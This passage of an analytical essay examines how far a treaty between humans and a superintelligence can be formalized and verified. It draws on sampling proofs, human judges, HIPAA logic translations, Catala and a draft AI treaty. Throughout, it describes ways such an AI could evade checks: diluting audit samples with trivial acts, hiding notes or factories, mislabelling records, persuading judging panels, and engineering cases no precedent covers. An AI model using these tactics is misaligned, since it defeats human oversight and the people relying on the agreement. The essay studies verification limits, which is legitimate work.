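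The method fails if the AI can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore. It therefore suits a laboratory that tests a model on its own computers, but a superintelligence with satellites and factories could store notes in places the verifier can't restore.

Robust proofs would suit terms about proportions. Suppose the AI promises that at least 90 per cent of its replies to officials are fair, and lists them, marking 97 per cent "fair". If the promise is false, more than 7 per cent of the marks must be wrong, and asking about 64 replies chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of revealing a wrong mark. If the AI marks only 90.1 per cent of the replies "fair", getting the same chance takes about 4,600 questions.

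Clause 7 could take this form if people agreed to tolerate some level of harm. The table shows how many of a million acts, chosen at random, a judge would have to examine for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful act.

| Harmful acts in the record | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 45,000 |
| 1 | 990,000 |

The less harm the human side will tolerate, the more questions it must answer. At ten minutes each, the questions in the last row would keep about 83 reviewers busy for a year, which a treaty organisation could afford. But a superintelligence that ran hospitals and factories might perform a billion acts a year, which would take more than 80,000 reviewers.

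Chen and colleagues suggest that people can often make a task robust through redundancy, such as by asking several judges and taking the majority. This protects against a judge's slip, but it doesn't make clause 7 robust. If 101 judges rule on each of a million acts, they give 101 million answers, and changing 51 answers about a single act still turns a clean record into a breach. That is about one answer in two million, so the computation is less robust than with one judge per act.

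Chen and colleagues' second protocol handles computations that aren't robust and needs only one call to the oracle. It requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree, so that a false answer at any point would also show up at a random point. Any finite database can be extended to such a polynomial, but a human judge can't, for the same reason that nobody can rule on act (12, 40, 7). Replacing the judge with a frozen neural network would avoid the problem, because the verifier can read the network's parameters and Shamir's theorem applies again. The AI could still look for acts that the network misjudges.

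### Judges who are not oracles

Unlike an oracle, people can give different answers to the same question depending on who asks and when, so the parties would have to say whose answers count. They could choose 101 people by lot for each question and go by the majority. If the whole population is split 51 to 49, such a panel sides with the larger group only about 58 per cent of the time, and two panels would disagree on nearly half of such questions. As the family and the travel agency did with their hotel expert, the parties can settle this by making the first panel's verdict final, in which case "harmful" means "called harmful by that panel".

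Once the verdict defines the term, an AI that changes people's minds also changes whether it has kept its promise. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the prover can't influence the oracle. But today's AI models already out-argue champion debaters, and a superintelligence could spend years shaping what future panels find acceptable before anyone asks them a question. The panel could judge from the record without hearing the AI's case, but people would not understand many of a superintelligence's acts without an explanation.

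Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review evidence that explanations can mislead. Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023), people questioned a single AI adviser that sometimes had to defend a wrong answer, and many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Splitting an argument into steps doesn't necessarily help. When Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step, verdicts on the same step varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

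The AI also decides which cases arise. Suppose its record contains 100 harmful acts in a million. Asking about 45,000 acts chosen at random would almost certainly uncover one. If the AI logs another 999 million trivial acts, such as reading a thermometer, the chance of finding a harmful act with the same number of questions falls below 1 in 200. The verifier could instead choose acts in proportion to the energy they use or the number of people they affect. The AI would then do harm through acts that score low on these measures, such as sending a single message to the right person.

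Judges' mistakes and loopholes in a precise substitute also matter more when the AI picks the cases, because it can limit itself to harmful acts that people would wrongly approve. Robustness doesn't protect against this, because it allows only a limited number of wrong answers, and every answer in such a record could be wrong.

### People as verifiers

In the protocols above, a program verifies claims and a person supplies verdicts that are correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead make the person the verifier and allow for her mistakes. She questions a language model about a claim, and each answer that passes a check adds to the evidence. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold, and rejects it if any check fails or she runs out of rounds. They assume two bounds for each round, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often she carries out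 the check wrongly. Under these assumptions, they prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever answers the model gives.

One example is a conference schedule that must meet 20 requirements to be free of clashes. If it breaks one, a human judge who checks a requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the clash, so she needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. But if she raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of her checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55 per cent of the time. More checks therefore make her more likely to reject true claims as well as false ones.

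Several short checks can still be better than one long one. To check that the product of two large tables of numbers A and B is C, a person can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes with probability at most one half, so it passes five independent checks at most about 3 per cent of the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, which uses assumed figures for mental effort, five such checks meet both error targets, while multiplying the tables directly with the same effort does not.

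The method requires every claim to be definitely true or false, whatever anyone thinks of it, as "this schedule has a clash" is. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value, so the model covers human error but not open texture, where a term's meaning leaves some cases unsettled. To use a claim such as "this act was harmful", the parties would first have to adopt a precise definition, and then they would no longer need human judgement to decide what "harmful" means.

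A person may also not be able to check a superintelligence at all. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a similar exchange with a language model in each role. One model defended its answer to a multiple-choice question, and a weaker one challenged the answer before accepting or rejecting it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 77 per cent of the answers without revision, and 84 per cent of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest.

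On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs of models did much worse. The answers their verifiers accepted were no more likely to be right than those they rejected, and sometimes less likely. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. The researchers could detect the failure because the exam has an answer key, which people judging a superintelligence's acts for harm would not have.

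## How much of a treaty survives the translation

Drafters can measure how much of an agreement survives formalization in three ways. They can count the clauses that can be written in logic, count the clauses that a program can decide from records alone, or ask how much of what people wanted from the agreement those clauses protect. The first figure is usually the highest, and it is the least informative.

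### The health-privacy rule

The best-measured case is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an American law that limits what hospitals, doctors and insurers may pass on about their patients. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates into logic the rules on transmitting information in HIPAA and in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which covers banks. HIPAA has 84 such clauses and GLBA has 15. With the legal text and explanations, the translation fills about 120 pages. It omits sections that set only abstract goals, such as a duty to establish standards for the security of customer records.

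Some clauses permit transmissions and others forbid them. HIPAA lets a hospital disclose information for treatment but, with a few exceptions, forbids it to disclose psychotherapy notes without the patient's authorisation. A transmission is lawful if at least one permitting clause covers it and it breaks no forbidding clause. An auditor who finds one permitting clause that applies can therefore ignore doubts about the other permitting clauses, but must resolve any doubts about the forbidding ones. The specimen agreement has no permitting clauses, so doubt about any of its eight promises leaves the AI's compliance in doubt.

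One GLBA clause refers to the law itself. A company that received customer data from a bank may pass the data to a third company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. To formalize this clause, DeYoung and colleagues needed a logic that allows a definition to refer to itself. An agreement would need such a definition if it said that anything the AI builds is also bound by the agreement.

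Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, then designed an algorithm that audits a hospital's log against the translated rules. They call a predicate objective if a program can decide it from the log, such as whether a message went from one person to another, and subjective if a person must decide it, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. Of the 881 atoms in the 84 clauses, 578 are subjective.

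In three clauses, a "for all" ranged over things that only a person could identify, which the algorithm cannot handle. Garg and colleagues therefore treated the whole passage as one subjective atom. The same method works on any text, including clause 7 with "harmful" as an atom, so every clause can always be written in logic.

The algorithm decides what it can and returns the rest as questions. One of its test policies requires a records department to answer a patient's request at the earliest feasible time, and within 30 days. Suppose Alice asks for her records on day 3, Bob from the records department sends her a message on day 11, and the log also has an entry for day 7. The program confirms that Bob works in the right department and that he met the deadline. It leaves three questions for a human auditor:

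- Does Bob's message contain Alice's records?
- Was it infeasible to answer on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to answer on day 7?

No question about day 5 remains, because the formula covers only moments that the log records. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always stops, that, given the log, the remaining questions are equivalent to the original rule, and that it never returns a question that could have been answered from the log. An AI could prove to a weak verifier that it had run such an algorithm correctly, and human judges would answer the remaining questions, subject to the limits on their time already described.

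The table shows how much of each clause a program could decide, on Garg and colleagues' estimate.

| Share of the clause's atoms that a program can decide | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80 per cent, but not all | 24 |
| At least half, but less than 80 per cent | 29 |
| Some, but less than half | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures assume that the hospital first does design work, such as standardising its message formats, that would let a program decide 402 of the 578 subjective atoms. Without that work, only one of the 84 clauses has no subjective atoms. Garg and colleagues also had no data on how often each clause comes up in a real hospital, so a rare clause counts as much as a common one.

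The earlier paper by DeYoung and colleagues was more encouraging. It estimated that hospitals could enforce 47 of the 84 clauses with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. This standard allows a little human work, and it lets a hospital check a procedure once, when designing it, instead of checking every message. An AI that proves something about its own design similarly reduces the need to check each of its actions.

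The design work raises the share of decidable atoms from 34 to 80 per cent, largely by asking senders for more labels. In the audit model, each message carries machine-readable tags recording whose information it contains and what it is for. Whether a message has a certain tag is an objective question, but Garg and colleagues point out that the tag may be inaccurate, and they treat what the message really contains as subjective. A hospital clerk has little to gain from a false tag, and an auditor can open the message, but an AI that labels its own shipments "medical supplies" may have a great deal to gain from mislabelling them. A higher share of decidable atoms could therefore mean only that the humans are trusting more of the AI's labels.

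A program that correctly decides most of a clause may still miss its purpose. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. After the design work, a program could decide four of the clause's six atoms. The suspicion is presumably one of the other two, since Garg and colleagues use such beliefs as their example of what a machine cannot determine. The four decidable atoms provide almost none of the clause's protection, because without the suspicion condition, as DeYoung and colleagues note, the hospital could give the police the records of anyone who had died.

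### The British Nationality Act

In 1986 Sergot, Sadri and colleagues published a logic program that covered a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. Much of the Act suits a program because it depends on facts such as where someone was born and who their parents were, but some requirements, such as that an applicant be of "good character", are too vague. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, the program leaves such concepts to the user, who confirms whether they apply. This works when the user is an official with no stake in the answer, but if the AI ran a similar program on its own acts, it would be judging its own compliance with the vague terms.

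The program also treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it true, a convention called negation as failure. Sergot and colleagues thought this acceptable where the Act lists every case in which a condition holds. It is also fairly safe for citizenship, because applicants have every reason to supply the evidence. It would be dangerous in clause 6, because the program would treat a factory missing from the log as one that nobody had built. Garg and colleagues instead mark each atom true, false or unknown, and an unknown atom stays in the list of questions until someone finds more data.

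Legislators can also decide what to conclude when evidence is missing. The British Nationality Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a state must report any planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to the treaty's agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period only by giving notice. Under a similar rule, a superintelligence could send more requests than the humans could read, so the humans would want silence to count as refusal.

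### Does the formula match the text?

A proof about a formula helps only if the formula captures what the parties agreed. Nobody can prove formally that it does, because the proof would need a formal version of the text, and that version is the formula being checked. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, says we should ask whether a legal program considers all the relevant rules and facts, whether its formalization is correct, and whether its reasoning software is robust. Only the last question is technical. He concludes that "we cannot be sure of any formalization, ever", mainly because subjects such as human rights may have no agreed content to formalize. That reason is much weaker for a limit on tonnes or hours, although even the European limits on truck drivers' hours turned out to have several readings.

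DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) published their full HIPAA translation separately, in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*. It shows what careful experts lose when they translate a law into logic, most clearly in the rules on patients' access to their own records.

- A hospital may charge a "reasonable, cost-based fee" for copies. The translators left this out because it is unclear what counts as reasonable.
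- A hospital that refuses access must "promptly" refer a request for review, and the reviewer must decide "within a reasonable period of time". The formula contains the deadlines c₁, c₂ and c₃, with no values.
- A refusal must be in plain language and state certain things. The formula for that paragraph lists the things and has no atom for plain language.
- If the hospital does not hold the records but knows who does, it must tell the patient. The printed formula joins these three statements with "and", and requires the result of every refusal. Read literally, a hospital could never lawfully refuse access to records that it does hold.

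The translators marked the first two gaps themselves. The last looks like a mistake, in which they translated an "if" as an "and". A proof checker would not flag it, just as it would not flag the blanket notices under clause 6.

Several teams have translated parts of the same law, HIPAA. Michael May, Carl Gunter and Insup Lee encoded two versions of one section and found an ambiguity by computer analysis. Peifung Lam, John Mitchell and Sharada Sundaram encoded that section and two others in a simpler logic that stays close to the legal text. According to DeYoung and colleagues, this logic can't express a duty to do something later, such as answering a request within 60 days. The choice of language therefore affects which duties survive translation. The teams did not run their translations on the same cases, so their work does not show how often the verdicts would differ.

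An experiment from the early 2010s gives some idea of how much survives. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers, working separately, to automate the enforcement of speed limits, and gave them all the same speed data from a real hour-long commute by car. Some programs issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers differed over matters that the speed limit does not settle, such as whether driving above it for ten seconds is one offence or ten. A group given a specification reviewed by lawyers differed less, but still differed.

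AI models now do some of this translation. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes that a language model translate statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for law, and that a small, trusted program check the result. It reports that Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) used GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into Catala, and that 88.8 per cent of the code was syntactically valid. Newer models would probably do better. But syntactically valid code only has to obey the grammar of the language, so it can still get the law wrong, for example by setting a tax rate at 2 per cent instead of 20.

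Catala can detect some mistakes of substance. Its rules consist of a default and a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, it decides the case, and if two apply, the program reports a conflict. Suppose clause 8 forbids the AI to treat a person without consent, with one exception that permits emergency treatment and another that forbids any treatment the person has refused in writing. Both exceptions apply to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs blood and has refused transfusions in writing, so the drafters learn that they have to choose between them. If they had forgotten the exception for written refusals, the program would permit the transfusion without reporting anything. Work on Catala has also exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits, because people had to read the law closely enough to formalize it.

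Heydari and Leowald say their checker verifies the translation instead of assuming it is correct. Checks for conflicts, gaps and category errors do find bad translations, but they compare the program with itself, not with the statute, so the resulting guarantee is only that the answers follow from the formalized rules. The paper also cites work outside law that reached 99 per cent soundness by having models produce several formalizations and testing whether they were equivalent. If that meant a 1 per cent chance of error per clause, a treaty of 100 clauses would be translated without error only about 37 per cent of the time.

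Comparing translations is still useful, because the equivalence of two formulas is a formal question. One sentence of the If Anyone Builds It draft requires chip production to stop at facilities where monitoring "is not feasible or implemented". One translator might take this to mean that monitoring is neither feasible nor implemented, and another that it is either infeasible or not implemented. The readings differ for a factory where monitoring is feasible but nobody has installed it. A program can find that case, and the parties can then say whether the factory must stop. Comparison doesn't catch an error that all the translators share, such as the missing words about plain language.

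The danger is greater if the superintelligence does the translating, because it would be a party to the agreement and would know better than any human reader what its formula permitted. Humans could ask it to prove properties of the formula, for example that no record containing a forbidden item satisfies it, but they would have to think of the right properties to ask about.

If the parties signed the formula itself, there would be no separate text for it to match, but a misplaced "and" would become binding. They could instead agree that the ordinary words prevail over the formula, but then someone would have to interpret the words. Sileno favours a version of this in which people can appeal against automated decisions and courts can overrule them. With a superintelligence, that arrangement depends on the AI accepting the ruling.

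### The specimen agreement, clause by clause

The table brings together the formal version of each clause, the choices behind it and what it leaves out.

| Clause | Kind of predicate | What the parties stipulate | What people still judge | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute cap | A sum compared with a number (safety property) | Unit, chips covered, window, margin of error | When to revise the cap | Gains from better algorithms; analogue chips |
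| 2. Sunlight | Readings compared with two minimums (safety property) | Satellites, minimums, tolerance | Nothing | Who caused the dimming; which wavelengths arrive |
| 3. Banned constructions | No match between a design and a list (safety property) | Matching programs, components covered | What to add to the list | Dangers that nobody has listed |
| 4. No more capable system | Files identical to approved ones (safety property) | Approved files in place of "capable" | Which new programs to approve | Ability gained from notes and tools |
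| 5. No interference in government | Two conditions on logs and two hyperproperties | Map, registry, daily volume, protected votes | Which effects of a vote to permit | Paid campaigns, bought newspapers, misleading advice |
| 6. Notice of facilities | A deadline for every start (safety property) | Size threshold, map squares, clock | Nothing | Small or buried sites |
| 7. No harm | A comparison of two runs of a causal model | Model, welfare table, baseline, limits on risk | Whether the model is right | Harms that the model omits |
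| 8. Respect for autonomy | Worst-case probabilities in a model, with conditions on logs and on the AI's design | Goals, minimum odds, word limit, consent rule | Whether the model is right; whether consent was free | Whether people decide for their own reasons |

All eight clauses have a formal version, but only by stipulation. Given complete records, a program can decide five of them: clauses 2 and 6 with no further judgement, clause 1 until someone revises the cap, and clauses 3 and 4 as long as people keep the lists up to date. It can partly decide clause 5 from logs, and its verdict on clauses 7 and 8 is only as reliable as the model.

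Counting clauses treats them as equally important, which few people would accept. Suppose people divided 100 points among the clauses by how much they valued each, giving 40 to clause 7, 20 to clause 8, 15 to clause 5 and 5 to each of the others. The five decided clauses would be 63 per cent of the agreement by number but only 25 per cent by value. An AI could keep all five while poisoning a river with an unlisted chemical or threatening to cut off a country's medicine supply.

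The points understate the value of the decided clauses in one respect, because limiting an AI's means also limits harms that nobody has defined. An AI with less computing power can run fewer copies to persuade voters, so clause 1 also provides some of the protection intended by clauses 5 and 8. But the decided clauses also tend to fail together. One hidden factory that makes its own chips could break clauses 1, 3, 4 and 6 at once without appearing in any official record. Clause 2 would still work, because human satellites measure the sunlight directly, without relying on the AI's records.

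### A draft treaty, paragraph by paragraph

No full text of an agreement between humans and a superintelligence exists to compare with this tally. The closest is the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, in which states promise one another not to build a superintelligence. Its limits on training, chips and research take up 29 paragraphs in Articles IV to IX. The table sorts these paragraphs by whether a program could check that a state had complied, assuming the records were complete and honest and the parties had written the missing annexes. A recorded decision by the treaty's agency, such as a permit, counts as data.

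| Article | Fully decidable | Partly decidable | Not decidable | No duty on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV. Training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| V. Location of chips | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| VI. Chip production | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| VII. Use of chips | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| VIII. Restricted research | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| IX. Checks on research | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

Of the 20 paragraphs that place duties on states, eight are fully decidable, including the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the duty to update a register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. The partly decidable paragraphs typically attach a vague exception or a forbidden motive to a precise rule. For example, a state must give 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, but in an emergency it may give notice "as soon as practicable". It must also bring its large clusters into declared facilities within 120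 days, and it must not split them up to evade that requirement. Another reader might classify a few paragraphs differently, but the pattern would probably hold.

The count of eight is generous, because at least five of the eight terms depend on the agency's judgment. For example, a state must switch off its AI hardware if the agency judges that it cannot verify how the state is using the hardware. A program can check whether the agency made this finding and whether the power is off, but not whether the finding was reasonable.

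The decidable paragraphs also depend on paragraphs that are not decidable. The training thresholds, for instance, rely on the research limits in Article VIII, whose boundaries are a matter of judgement. A program could fully check only one duty in Article VIII, which is that each state sends a representative to the division that interprets the ban.

Outside these six articles, the draft is most precise about voting and least precise about force. An amendment needs the support of a third of the states to be considered and acceptance by all of them to take effect. Under another paragraph, an amendment is approved if the agency's council recommends it and no state rejects it within 90 days. A silent state has not accepted the amendment, so the two rules conflict unless a translator makes the second an exception to the first, as Catala allows. Article XII lets a state, as a last resort, sabotage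 or bomb another state's AI facilities if there is "credible evidence" that the other state is about to develop superintelligence and the attack is "necessary and proportionate". A program could check whether the attacker had published the required statement of its reasons, but it could not determine from any record whether the evidence was credible or the attack necessary and proportionate.

The agency could make more of the draft decidable over time by ruling on cases. Heydari and Leowald describe a method from the philosopher John Horty, who models precedents as rankings of reasons. Suppose a court bans a moped from a park because its speed endangers walkers, and holds that this outweighs its use for recreation. A motor scooter that raises the same two considerations must then be banned too, and a program could derive that from the earlier ruling. A child's tricycle poses no danger, so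 under the precedent it is not banned. An ambulance raises a reason that the court never weighed, so the next court is free to decide. The research division could record its rulings in this form, and fewer projects would be left unsettled if new ones resembled old ones. But a superintelligence that designed its own projects could ensure that each raised a reason no ruling had weighed.
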